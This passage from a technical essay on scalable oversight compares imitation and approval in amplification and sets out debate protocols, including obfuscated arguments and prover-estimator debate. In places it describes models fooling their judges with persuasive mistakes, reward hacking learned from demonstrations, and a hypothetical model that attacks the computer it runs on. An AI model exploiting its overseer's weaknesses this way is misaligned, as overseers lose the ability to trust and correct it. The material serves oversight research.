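| Causal | Score and quality are merely correlated, so raising one does not raise the other | Almost entirely prevents it |
| Adversarial | A system with other goals exploits the score | Prevents it at the optimum, though not before |

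Training can fail seriously before it reaches the optimum. A partly trained model may have learned a crude substitute for the target, or it may imitate well only because that helps it pursue another goal later. Hubinger's condition concerns the target, so it does not guarantee what a model learns before reaching it.

Hubinger prefers imitation because its optimum is HCH, a tree of people. Researchers can examine the tree's parts and reason about how they interact, and he expects a tree of carefully instructed people to be aligned. Reaching HCH exactly would require the training data to keep growing.

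The optimum of approval-based amplification is harder to describe. Hubinger argues that it differs from the answer HCH would rate most highly, because each round trains the model to maximise a rating and the next overseer then consults copies of that model. An overseer who asks how long a repaired bridge would last gets a reply from a model trained to say whatever earns a high rating, then uses that reply to rate the whole recommendation. People and models trained this way therefore alternate down the tree, and a persuasive mistake about steel can distort the rating at the top. Hubinger also distrusts debate, partly because nobody knows what optimal play would look like.

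One possible fix is to have raters write their own answers before scoring how closely the model's answer matches. Hubinger doubts this would work, because the raters still see the model's answer and it may change their thinking. Committing to an answer first did make Zhou's judges much harder to fool, even though they could see the policy's solution. But those judges could solve nearly all the problems themselves, and a recommendation about a bridge leaves more room for persuasion than a number does.

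One commenter on Hubinger's argument objected that for any model with optimal outputs, there could be another that produces the same outputs but first attacks the computer it runs on. A loss function based only on answers cannot distinguish the two. Hubinger replied that the definition should include every channel through which a model affects the world, which makes the condition much harder to check. Another commenter pointed out that people instructed to answer only simple arithmetic questions would form a safe but useless HCH. Hubinger accepted this and restated his claim to say that careful instructions are more likely to leave HCH too weak to compete with other systems than to leave it misaligned.

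Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, make a related argument about models that copy individual people. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A model that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be an obviously poor imitation. They also answer six counterarguments, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that excellent prediction may require a goal-directed component that decides what to think about, and that this component might seize resources to predict better. Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have never visibly affected anything outside the computation it belongs to. The simplest account of those choices is that they affect only that computation, so the component would have no reason to act on the outside world.

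The argument that imitation is safe is stronger for copying one person than for HCH, because a tree of thousands of people can produce results that none of them would choose, as societies sometimes do. The argument also concerns extinction, so it doesn't rule out persuasive bad advice, which is well within the range of human behaviour.

### When the overseer searches

Saunders had already argued that the two methods can come to the same thing. His notation uses Y for the question, D for the set of possible answers, M1 for the current model and M2 for the amplified overseer. What he calls the imitation update works as follows:

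1. Take an answer from M1 and call it X*.
2. Sample another answer X from D and ask M2 how good each of them is.
3. If M2 rates X higher, let X replace X*.
4. After many samples, train the model to make X* more likely, using the gradient ∇p(X*).

Here p is the probability the model gives an answer, and ∇ marks the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises a quantity fastest. The alternative is REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm. It samples an answer X from M1 and changes the parameters by an amount proportional to

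M2("How good is answer X to Y?") · ∇log p(X).

With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both updates lead to the answer in D that M2 rates highest.

Computer scientist Wei Dai and AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that the first procedure is not really imitation. Shah noted that replacing M2's rating with any other reward turns the procedure into an ordinary reinforcement learning method. Hubinger later classed both of Saunders's procedures as approval-based. Saunders answered that he meant imitation of a person who is free to do anything, including searching for the highest-rated answer. Developers could tell people to search less, but this may make the system less capable, and someone would have to work out what kind of limited search is safe.

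Current training methods blur the distinction further. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* (2026) describes a method called RAFT, which samples several answers to each question, ranks them by reward and trains the model to imitate the best. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) treats RAFT as a form of REINFORCE in which every reward is 1 or 0. When an answer X has a reward of 1, the gradient is ∇log p(X), which is the usual update for imitating X, and when the reward is 0, there is no update.

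*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found RAFT competitive on reasoning tasks with PPO and GRPO, two more elaborate and widely used reinforcement learning algorithms. This shows that imitating selected answers can be a powerful form of optimisation, though the comparison covered task performance, not judge hacking.

Selection also compounds over rounds. Consider again the pool of 100 answers in which the judge ranks one persuasive mistake above the 60 correct answers. Suppose the overseer asks the model for four drafts and keeps the one it rates highest, and the model learns to reproduce these choices perfectly. In the next round, each draft is already the best of four, so the overseer's choice is the best of 16. After r rounds, the model behaves like best-of-n with n = 4^r.

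| Rounds | Equivalent n | Average rating | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.55 | 60% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.70 | 94% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.74 | 85% |
| 3 | 64 | 0.82 | 53% |
| 4 | 256 | 0.93 | 8% |

The overseer never compares more than four drafts, but after four rounds the model usually gives the persuasive mistake. Training with REINFORCE also favours that answer. In the simplest policy, with one adjustable parameter per answer, the average update to each parameter is the answer's probability times the amount by which its rating exceeds the mean. At the start, the persuasive mistake's parameter therefore rises about 2.6 times as fast as that of each correct answer.

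These calculations keep the ratings fixed, but amplification should make them more accurate each round. The scheme works only if the overseer learns to recognise the persuasive mistake before selection makes it common.

Imitation therefore lowers the optimisation pressure only to the extent that the overseer's own search is limited. An overseer who works out an answer from its parts applies little pressure, while one who chooses among many drafts may apply as much as reinforcement learning does. Developers should record how many candidates the overseer compares, how it generates them and how many rounds of distillation follow. Saunders would use imitation wherever a problem can be solved without searching through many candidates, but he worries that many problems can't be.

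The research nonprofit FAR.AI took a more favourable view of imitation in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). It rated the model's incentive to exploit its overseer as low under imitative amplification and high under RLHF, debate and recursive reward modelling. It still rated the overall risk of imitative amplification as medium, because a model that consults copies of itself may know their weaknesses well, and one bad sub-answer can spread through the tree. These assessments are subjective, and Saunders's argument implies that the low incentive depends on an overseer who does not search for high ratings.

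### Wei Dai and Christiano on holes in the overseer

Wei Dai worried that, over long training, a model would find any answer the overseer wrongly rates highly. Once the model happened to produce such an answer, the high rating would reinforce it until the model gave it routinely. He suspected that experiments at the time had mostly avoided this problem because they used too little computation.

Wang's later experiments show that little optimisation may be needed to fool a judge. The two judges that were fooled fastest reached a fooled fraction of 0.5 after about 19 steps of 64 answers each, or roughly 1,200 answers.

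Wei Dai also asked why amplification needed reinforcement learning. Developers normally use reinforcement learning because they lack demonstrations, because ratings are cheaper, or because they want a model to outperform its teachers. An amplified overseer can demonstrate answers at the level the developers want the model to reach, so he thought reinforcement learning would add little.

Christiano suggested some ways to restrain the training, such as keeping the model close to an attempted imitation. But he thought developers would have to fix the overseer's vulnerabilities anyway. Searching through many actions for the one with the highest estimated value is a good way to solve problems, and a system that could not do this safely would lose out to systems that search anyway. The people in an amplified group also optimise when they look for good answers, so imitation would not remove the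 need for a secure overseer.

Wei Dai replied that a search run by the overseer is likely to be safer than one run by a training algorithm. The overseer understands the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to consider and how to avoid generating dangerous ones. For the bridge, it might compare only repair plans that engineers already use. Reinforcement learning tries whatever the model produces, under restrictions that the developers set in advance for all questions.

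This advantage is real, but the earlier calculation shows its limits. Small searches can add up over repeated distillation, and an overseer cannot deliberately avoid a flaw it doesn't know about. Wei Dai's argument weakens as the overseer relies less on building candidates from methods it understands and more on picking from answers it could not have produced.

Saunders agreed that holes threaten both methods and suggested making the overseer examine answers more thoroughly as the model produces more of them. If each answer has a 1% chance of being a mistake that fools the overseer, 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of including at least one such mistake. If extra scrutiny reduced the chance to 1%/k² for the kth sample, the total risk would stay below 1.7% however long the search continued. This depends on extra scrutiny eventually exposing every persuasive mistake, and Saunders acknowledged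 that nobody had yet demonstrated this. He also suggested rejecting many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one.

### When the model cannot copy the overseer

Christiano's main objection to imitation is that the model may be unable to do what it is copying. His post *Against mimicry* on the website Arbital gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of attempts, taking about three seconds, and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does.

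By several natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so only the robot's failures match anything the person does. If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the person's behaviour is log(1/0.05), or 3.0 nats, but any chance of a slow success makes the divergence infinite. A strict imitator therefore learns to avoid the slow successes that the developers want.

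Amplification makes this mismatch hard to avoid. The overseer becomes more capable as it consults more copies of the model, and eventually the model can no longer reproduce the overseer's work in a single answer. A model asked to copy an expert group's recommendation for the bridge might reproduce its confident tone without being able to do the engineering. An approval signal could instead reward a simpler but still useful recommendation that the model can produce.

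Christiano's fallback is to maximise a rating of how well the model reproduces the intended behaviour, which brings back the optimisation pressure that imitation was meant to avoid. Wei Dai suggested instead that the overseer simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. The overseer could make the lessons harder until the model stopped learning well, then return to an easier level or try another explanation. Wei Dai reported getting no reply to this idea.

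Later methods show that a signal based on imitation can also reward bad answers. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model scores them, so the student learns from its own mistakes as well as from finished demonstrations. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) analyses this as reinforcement learning, with the teacher's signal as the reward. In one set-up, the signal favoured answers that were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's own. In another, which used Qwen3-4B, the relationship reversed and training collapsed. Training recovered when the researchers masked pathological answers, and did not collapse when they began with a better-prepared student.

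This result fits the gap in Hubinger's argument between an optimum and the training that leads to it. A student that copied the teacher perfectly would not have these faults, but the teacher's scores can be misleading on answers it would never have written. Developers who distil this way should check the teacher's scores against reference answers before training, as they would when testing a judge.

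### Security amplification

Christiano hoped to make the overseer harder to exploit through security amplification. This aims to turn a policy A into a policy A⁺ for which inputs that cause bad behaviour are harder for an attacker to find. Developers would then distil A⁺ and repeat the process, so that each new policy had fewer of the original person's weaknesses.

*Universality and security amplification*, also by Christiano, distinguishes this from reliability amplification, which reduces occasional, independent failures. If each of three copies fails independently 1% of the time, a majority fails only about 0.03% of the time. But voting doesn't help against an argument that would mislead every copy. Zhou's judges also shared weaknesses, so voting gave them little protection.

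The main proposal for security amplification is meta-execution, in which no copy reads the whole input. Suppose a contractor submits a long argument for replacing the bridge. One copy might see a single sentence. Another might consider only whether a conclusion follows from two premises, and ask other copies what the premises mean. A deceptive passage would have to mislead the copies even after they had divided and rephrased it. Copies can also vary their behaviour at random, which makes it harder for an attacker to steer them towards a particular harmful phrase.

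Some deceptions might survive because an argument could persuade the overseer and still seem convincing when the overseer reviewed how it had done so, and so on at every level of review. Christiano was unsure whether to call such an argument wrong. He also considered questions that people answer by intuition and cannot break down further, where an attacker might exploit a single faulty intuition.

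Wei Dai compared dividing a task into sub-tasks to programming, where the division itself can introduce errors. Other critics noted that a group of copies can carry out arbitrary computations even if each copy sees very little, so an attack might control the whole group without corrupting any one member. Christiano later said that meta-execution could not work on its own, but he still found the basic approach plausible.

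The approach also fits poorly with Hubinger's case for imitation. The approach gains security by showing each overseer only small pieces of information, and Hubinger doubts that such overseers can do very much. His preferred version lets people see more, which exposes them to more of an attacker's text.

Even successful security amplification would remove only the weaknesses inherited from people. It would not remove those introduced by machine learning or protect an overseer from the model it is currently training. Developers therefore can't rely on it as an existing safeguard when choosing between approval and imitation.

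### Recursive reward modelling

Recursive reward modelling is an approval-based method. It is a form of RLHF in which people evaluate an agent with help from other agents, trained the same way on easier evaluation tasks. In the bridge example, one assistant might check the cost estimates and another the traffic forecast before a person rates the recommendation.

The assistants may make that rating much more accurate, but the agent still learns to maximise it. The assistants have also learned to maximise ratings, so Hubinger's objection to rating-seeking models inside the tree applies here too.

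Jan Leike and colleagues, who proposed the scheme in 2018, recognised that an agent might learn to produce inputs that the reward model overrates. They thought better reward models could solve this problem in principle, but said it might be the approach's greatest weakness. They cited successful experiments with simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated movement as evidence that agents might avoid the problem in practice. Wei Dai replied that limited computation could explain those successes.

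### Training on demonstrations or on ratings

None of the recent experiments tests a full amplification tree with both imitation and approval as targets. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) comes closest, using the same kind of weak supervisor for both. In most of its experiments, a small language model wrote demonstrations for a larger model to imitate. A second copy of the small model, trained to compare answers, then chose the better answer in each pair the larger model produced. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, database queries and following instructions safely, and the models had between 2 and 70 billion parameters.

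The larger model consistently outperformed the small one it was trained to imitate, but fell far short of what it achieved with correct demonstrations. The researchers then trained the larger model on the comparisons using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. Several rounds of DPO brought little or no improvement, and sometimes made the model worse. DPO did help when an evaluator with access to the truth made the comparisons instead, so the weak supervision was a large part of the problem.

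DPO includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The model learned to exploit the supervisor's errors when this penalty was small, but when it was large, the model could not move far enough to unlearn the mistakes it had copied from the demonstrations.

Ye and colleagues got better results by using the comparisons to correct the demonstrations. They split the data in half, trained a model on each half and had it write new answers for the other half. The supervisor chose between the old and new answers. The researchers replaced at most 15% of the demonstrations per round, then trained a fresh model on the revised data. This method, called iterative label refinement, beat DPO in all four pairings of task and models. Replacing demonstrations without the supervisor's comparisons made performance worse, so even unreliable comparisons were useful.

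The refined models also had a higher KL divergence from the starting model than the DPO models did. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL divergence was a poor guide to how much different methods had exploited the supervisor's errors.

This is good evidence for using weak supervision gently, but it does not show that pure imitation beats approval. Iterative label refinement is a mild form of Saunders's search-then-imitate procedure, because the supervisor picks the better of two answers before training begins. It limits how many labels are replaced and restarts training each round, which slows the build-up of errors. More rounds might still favour persuasive mistakes, as selecting from the pool of 100 answers did.

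A smaller study with human supervisors found the same ordering. Paid workers wrote 1,000 responses to instructions, spending one or two minutes on each, and then compared answers in 30 to 60 seconds. One worker described a random forest, a machine learning method, as an unmapped area of woodland, and another worker chose the model's correct explanation instead. Label refinement improved steadily over two rounds, while DPO either improved slowly or soon levelled off. These results resembled those from the earlier runs with reliable comparisons, probably because the workers could judge these answers well in a short time. The study therefore provides little evidence about people who oversee work they can't understand. DPO also differs from the reinforcement learning that developers would use in approval-based amplification.

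In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the amplification loop. A strong model answered a question, a weaker model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. In one test, the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 worked with a critic of 3.8 billion parameters. On IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, the share of correct answers rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. The strong model answers twice in this process, so part of these gains may come from the extra attempt.

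For distillation, Jin and colleagues used the strong model with the criticism as the teacher, and trained the same model without the criticism to match the teacher's behaviour. Performance improved over successive rounds of training. However, they kept a criticism for training only if it led to a correct answer, which they could check only because they knew the correct answers. This filter matters because they also found that misleading criticism could reduce performance. Their result shows that a model can learn from a weaker critic, but not how developers would select good criticism on questions nobody can check.

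Imitation can cope worse with poor supervision than reinforcement learning does. *RECIPE* (2026) used instructional videos to train models to plan the steps of everyday procedures. Training a 3-billion-parameter model to imitate automatically produced descriptions lowered its score on unfamiliar tasks from 23.1 to 13.7. Reinforcement learning held up well on the same noisy data. It rewarded plans that matched the videos themselves, so it could catch errors that imitation would have copied. For amplification, the quality of the two training signals can matter more than the choice between imitation and approval, so developers should test both methods on their own tasks.

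The methods can also work in sequence. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) studied reinforcement learning with scarce data, noisy rewards or rewards based on a majority vote. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned substantially under these conditions only after imitating written-out reasoning. Demonstrations with just final answers were not enough. This supports the early steps of the amplification loop, in which a model learns how experts divide a question and combine the results.

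But demonstrations can teach models bad habits that persist into later training. *Countdown-Code* (2026) had models imitate about 15,600 examples, 1.2% of which showed reward hacking, and then applied reinforcement learning. Those few examples had a large effect on how much some models later hacked, including models that had previously resisted it. Two smaller models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, hacked in fewer than 20% of cases. A developer who follows imitation with approval should therefore check the overseer's demonstrations for even rare cases of reward hacking before reinforcement learning starts.

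## Setting up a debate so that an opponent checks the answer

In amplification, copies of a model help the overseer, but none of them earns a reward for proving another wrong. Debate adds that reward by having two models argue before a judge, who can declare only one of them the winner.

### The game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed these rules:

1. Two debaters see a question.
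2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, and training makes each debater better at winning.

Once training is over, developers can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

One of their examples is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first debater, proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when neither side can say anything more to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the debaters think will decide the matter, rather than every argument about every destination.

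In a debate, Alice searches for an answer that wins the judge's approval as hard as she would under direct judging, and she may well find a persuasive mistake. But Bob, usually a copy of the same model, searches equally hard for a statement that would turn the judge against it. In the earlier pool of 100 answers, best-of-n selected a wrong answer because the judge scored one persuasive mistake above the 60 correct answers. If an opponent could lower that mistake's score below those of the correct answers, drawing more answers would raise accuracy.

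However, Bob searches just as hard for a misleading objection when Alice is right, so the truth needs some advantage. Irving and colleagues base the proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at every Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. They regard this as an empirical claim that may hold for some questions and judges but not others. The game also has to stay zero-sum, because two debaters who shared a reward could agree on the same lie.

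"AI Safety via Debate" tested the idea on images of handwritten digits, with a small image classifier as the judge. One debater argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, six in all. The debaters were not trained, and each picked its pixels by simulating 10,000 continuations of the game with full access to the judge. The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when given six random pixels, while the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

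These results depended on a rule that the liar name a false digit in advance. When the liar could change the lie during the game, the honest side's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9, while the judge's errors on random pixels were more scattered, so the search had found the judge's weak points. The rules also limited how the honest debater could respond, because debaters could reveal only lit pixels and so could not show the judge an empty space where an 8 would have a stroke.

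### One path through 1,024 leaves

The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve only problems in the class P, which are quick to solve. If someone proposes a solution, the judge can also solve problems in NP, such as large sudoku puzzles, which are quick to check but may be slow to solve. If an opponent then rebuts the proposal, the judge can settle whether any proposal survives every possible rebuttal.

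Each further statement adds another layer. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves.

For example, suppose the question is how many numbers from 1 to 1,024 are prime. The true answer is 172, but the proposer claims 173. The critic asks for a separate count for each half of the range. If the two counts don't add up to 173, the judge can see the contradiction. If they do, at least one of them is false, and the critic picks a false one to dispute. The proposer must then split that half in the same way.

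| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 513–1,024 | 76 | 75 |
| 769–1,024 | 38 | 37 |
| 897–1,024 | 19 | 18 |
| 961–1,024 | 11 | 10 |
| 993–1,024 | 6 | 5 |
| 993–1,008 | 2 | 1 |
| 1,001–1,008 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,001–1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,003–1,004 | 1 | 0 |
| 1,003 | 1 | 0 |

After ten splits, the dispute has come down to whether 1,003 is prime. It is not, because 17 × 59 = 1,003, so the proposer loses. The full argument is a tree that branches in two at each split and has 1,024 leaves, but the judge checks only ten additions and one leaf, and never sees the true counts in the last column. If the proposer had answered 172 and given correct counts throughout, the critic would have had no false count to pick, and any path would have led to a true leaf.

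### What the argument assumes

The proof assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the example, the critic has to know at each split which half contains the false count. A critic who chose at random would reach the false leaf in only one of 1,024 debates on average, and one who chose correctly 90% of the time would reach it in only about 35%. Near-perfect play is therefore much less reliable than perfect play when the tree is deep, and Irving and colleagues say they have no solid argument that near-perfect debaters will be honest.

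Training may also fail to settle at the optimum. For example, both debaters might learn to be honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. Training against saved earlier versions of the debaters can sometimes break this cycle.

The problem must also divide into steps that the judge can check one at a time. The method can verify a long simulation if each step has a single correct result, but it is less reliable when the steps involve chance. If a debater claims that 1,000 coin tosses all came up heads, each toss is plausible on its own, but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely. Debaters may also be unable to reduce a judgement to one decisive point when it depends on weighing many considerations together.

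Developers can check whether a debate is converging by asking the judge for a verdict after each statement. If the verdict still switches back and forth over the last few statements, the judge is probably responding to whoever spoke last.

### Optimal play before a human judge

The theorem describes optimal play before an ideal judge. Hubinger's main objection to debate is that nobody knows what optimal play would look like before a human judge. Researchers would have to understand superhuman play in a game where people assess arbitrary strings of characters, which they would not have to do with HCH. He also doubts that an opponent is enough protection, because a false claim may be easier to defend than a true one if it offers fewer points to attack or has more rhetorical force.

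Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some threshold of judging skill above which only the debaters' ability limits debate, but they accept that nobody knows whether people are above it. They propose to find out by assigning one debater to lie and seeing whether the honest one still wins. If honesty beat every liar, it would be the best strategy. But an experiment can include only the liars available at the time, and Hubinger worries about liars better than any that researchers have tested.

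Another response is to restrict the debate. Saunders suggested limiting debaters to statements people had written in advance or direct quotations from a human text, and having a sceptical judge discard anything they don't understand. Researchers could reason about such a debate more easily, but it would support fewer answers. Limiting debaters to short statements is a milder restriction. Irving and colleagues think one short sentence is unlikely to take control of a judge's mind, so the opponent should have time to point out the attempt.

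Hubinger's objection therefore remains strong for unrestricted debate between models much more capable than their judge. It is weaker when the rules limit what a debater can do, as in the prime-counting game, where the proposer gives numbers and the critic only picks a range.

### How a biased judge shifts the equilibrium

Random and systematic errors by the judge have very different effects. Suppose the judge in the prime-counting game gets 10% of leaves wrong at random. Against a good critic, a proposer who answers 172 still wins 90% of the time, and one who answers 173 wins only 10%. Honesty remains the best strategy, although its reward is noisier.

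Suppose the judge is right about every other number but firmly believes that 1,003 is prime. A proposer who answers 173 wins, because the dispute in the table ends at 1,003. A proposer who answers 172 loses, because the critic can steer the dispute to the same number. At equilibrium, the answer is 173, which is also the count the judge would reach by checking all 1,024 numbers without help. One error in 1,024 leaves is enough to make the answer wrong because the debaters choose which leaf the judge sees.

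Debaters can sometimes compensate for a bias. If the rules allowed one more statement, the honest side could show the judge that 17 × 59 = 1,003. A commenter on Hubinger's post *Synthesizing amplification and debate* gives a more general example, in which a model advises a person playing rock-paper-scissors. The ideal is to play each move a third of the time, but whenever the model recommends paper, the person has a one-in-three chance of playing rock instead. The model should therefore recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%, so that the person still plays each move equally often.

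This correction would fail if the person switched from paper to rock more than half the time, because rock would then come up more often than paper whatever the advice. Similarly, debaters learn to say whatever works on their particular judge, and whether this can still lead to the truth depends partly on how strong the judge's bias is.

People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, which is known as belief bias. Irving and colleagues suggest using several judges, selecting or training better ones, changing their instructions, and setting aside questions that people judge badly. Using several judges helps mainly with errors they don't share.

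Irving later divided the safety of debate into two questions. The first is whether the full computation would be safe, despite the judge's errors, if someone checked every branch. The second is whether training for debate produces the result of such a computation. A systematic bias in the judge can make even the full computation unsafe, in which case better debaters won't help.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

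Even an unbiased judge has trouble when neither debater can find the mistake. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe how this problem emerged when people debated physics questions. The researchers had already changed the rules several times to stop other dishonest tactics. For instance, a debater could use an ambiguous term and choose its meaning later, once it was clear which meaning would help. To prevent this, they added cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate continued.

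The scoring of uncertain claims also changed. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater gives that figure, and the dishonest one gives 99.99%. If the win goes to whoever assigned the actual outcome a higher probability, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. A logarithmic scoring rule, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, gives the honest debater an average score about 0.09 nats higher.

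None of these changes solved the obfuscated arguments problem. RSA-2048, for example, is a very large number that nobody is known to have factored. A quick test shows that it isn't prime but doesn't find its factors. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The opponent knows that at least one claim is false but not which, and splitting the ranges further doesn't help. A debater who could reliably pick the false claim could factor the number.

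Barnes and Christiano give a recipe for building such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and argue for two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false. It is the second if A is true and the first if A is false. The debater can defend each claim the same way, with new uncertain statements. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, of which exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. The judge would have to check half of them to have an even chance of finding it. The tree is the same size as in the prime-counting game, but here no critic can guide the judge to the false claim.

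They could construct arguments of this kind for every physics question they studied. An honest debater might object that the argument looks contrived, but true arguments can also be long and depend on every step. In two honest arguments about physics, each tree had about 30 nodes when less than half of it had been expanded, and the largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side. An expert may sense from long experience with similar problems that an argument is suspicious, but this intuition is hard to justify to a judge who lacks that experience.

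Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can support only arguments that are short enough to search for a single flaw or robust enough that overturning them would take many flaws. If an argument is short enough to search completely, the debaters could write it all out and have a model trained to imitate a human judge check every step, so there is much less reason to use a branching debate.

### Writing out the argument in full

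Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by requiring the debaters to do more of the work in advance. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras give a debate for any problem that a program, possibly a randomised one, can solve in T steps. The honest side needs computation on the order of T log T, and the judge makes a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. The honest side has a much better chance of winning, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate also allows for random errors in the judge's verdicts.

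The simplest version resembles the prime-counting game. One debater states what the program's memory contains halfway through the computation. The other chooses one half and asks what the memory contains at its midpoint, and they repeat this until they reach a single step that the verifier can check. For a computation of a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds. An honest debater with limited resources can expect a higher reward than its opponent, which *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* treats as a justification for training by self-play.

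The drawback is that the honest debater must be able to produce the whole argument in steps that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to write out, even when a model can reach the answer through a short chain of reasoning. A programmer model, for example, would have to document every part of its code in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies related protocols with a single prover and no opposing debater.

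### Prover–estimator debate

A different protocol keeps the short path through a large tree but gives the critic an easier task. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, replace the critic with an estimator, which only has to give probabilities. For a yes-or-no question, the protocol works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover receives a small initial reward if a random draw from that probability matches its answer.
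2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, then divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The verifier draws one combination at random using these probabilities and works out what it implies for the main claim. The prover gains if it was right about the direction of the estimator's error, and loses if it was wrong.
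5. The prover picks a subclaim whose probability it thinks is mistaken, and the process repeats from step 2 with that subclaim.
6. At the bottom of the tree, a human judgement takes the place of the random draw.

The reward in each round is

rᵏ · a · (outcome − p),

where p is the estimator's probability for the claim under discussion, and the outcome is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if false. The prover sets a to 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The round number k counts down to 0 and r is usually less than 1, so later rounds carry more weight. The estimator receives the opposite reward.

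Most importantly, the estimator no longer needs to locate the flaw. When a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, the estimator can reply that one of the claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. These probabilities are consistent with the number having factors, so the prover has no inconsistency to exploit. To gain an advantage, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about where the flaw is, but it built the argument without that knowledge.

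The same reasoning applies to the 1,024 claims built from formal logic. The estimator gives each leaf a 1/1,024 chance of being false. If the prover picks a leaf and says its probability of being true is too low, the prover gains 1/1,024 when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. The prover's average gain is therefore zero.

The estimator can use the same tactic against a true argument. Suppose a correct argument has 1,024 steps and needs every one of them. A dishonest estimator can claim that the argument certainly fails while giving each step only a 1/1,024 chance of being wrong. An honest prover can then show only a tiny error at any leaf. The protocol therefore needs a condition on how much small doubts can add up.

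### The stability condition

An argument is ρ-stable if making each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. This must hold at every node the debate might visit. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this, and anyone building on the protocol should use the newer definition.

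Suppose a conclusion rests on three subclaims, with a chance ε of error in each. If the conclusion needs all three, an error can overturn it with probability 3ε, so ρ is 3. If all three are true but any two would be enough, overturning the conclusion takes two errors at once, which has a probability of at most 1.5ε, so ρ is 1.5. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. The majority for the drug survives unless about a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

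The number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the depth of the tree. At ten levels, ρᵈ is about 58 when ρ is 1.5 and about 59,000 when ρ is 3. An ordinary recursive debate that chooses subclaims at random from three branches per level would also take about 59,000 debates to find a single flaw. The protocol therefore greatly reduces the number of debates needed for robust arguments, but reduces it little or not at all for arguments that depend on every step.

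The main theorem gives two bounds on a prover's average reward. If an honest prover can correctly answer every subclaim in a ρ-stable argument, its average reward is at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly all questions, whatever the estimator does. For any prover that gives the correct answer with probability c, there is an estimator that limits its average reward to c/ρᵈ⁺¹ plus a small error term. Only the first bound depends on stability, so unstable arguments can cause the protocol to reject true answers but don't make lying a good strategy for the prover.

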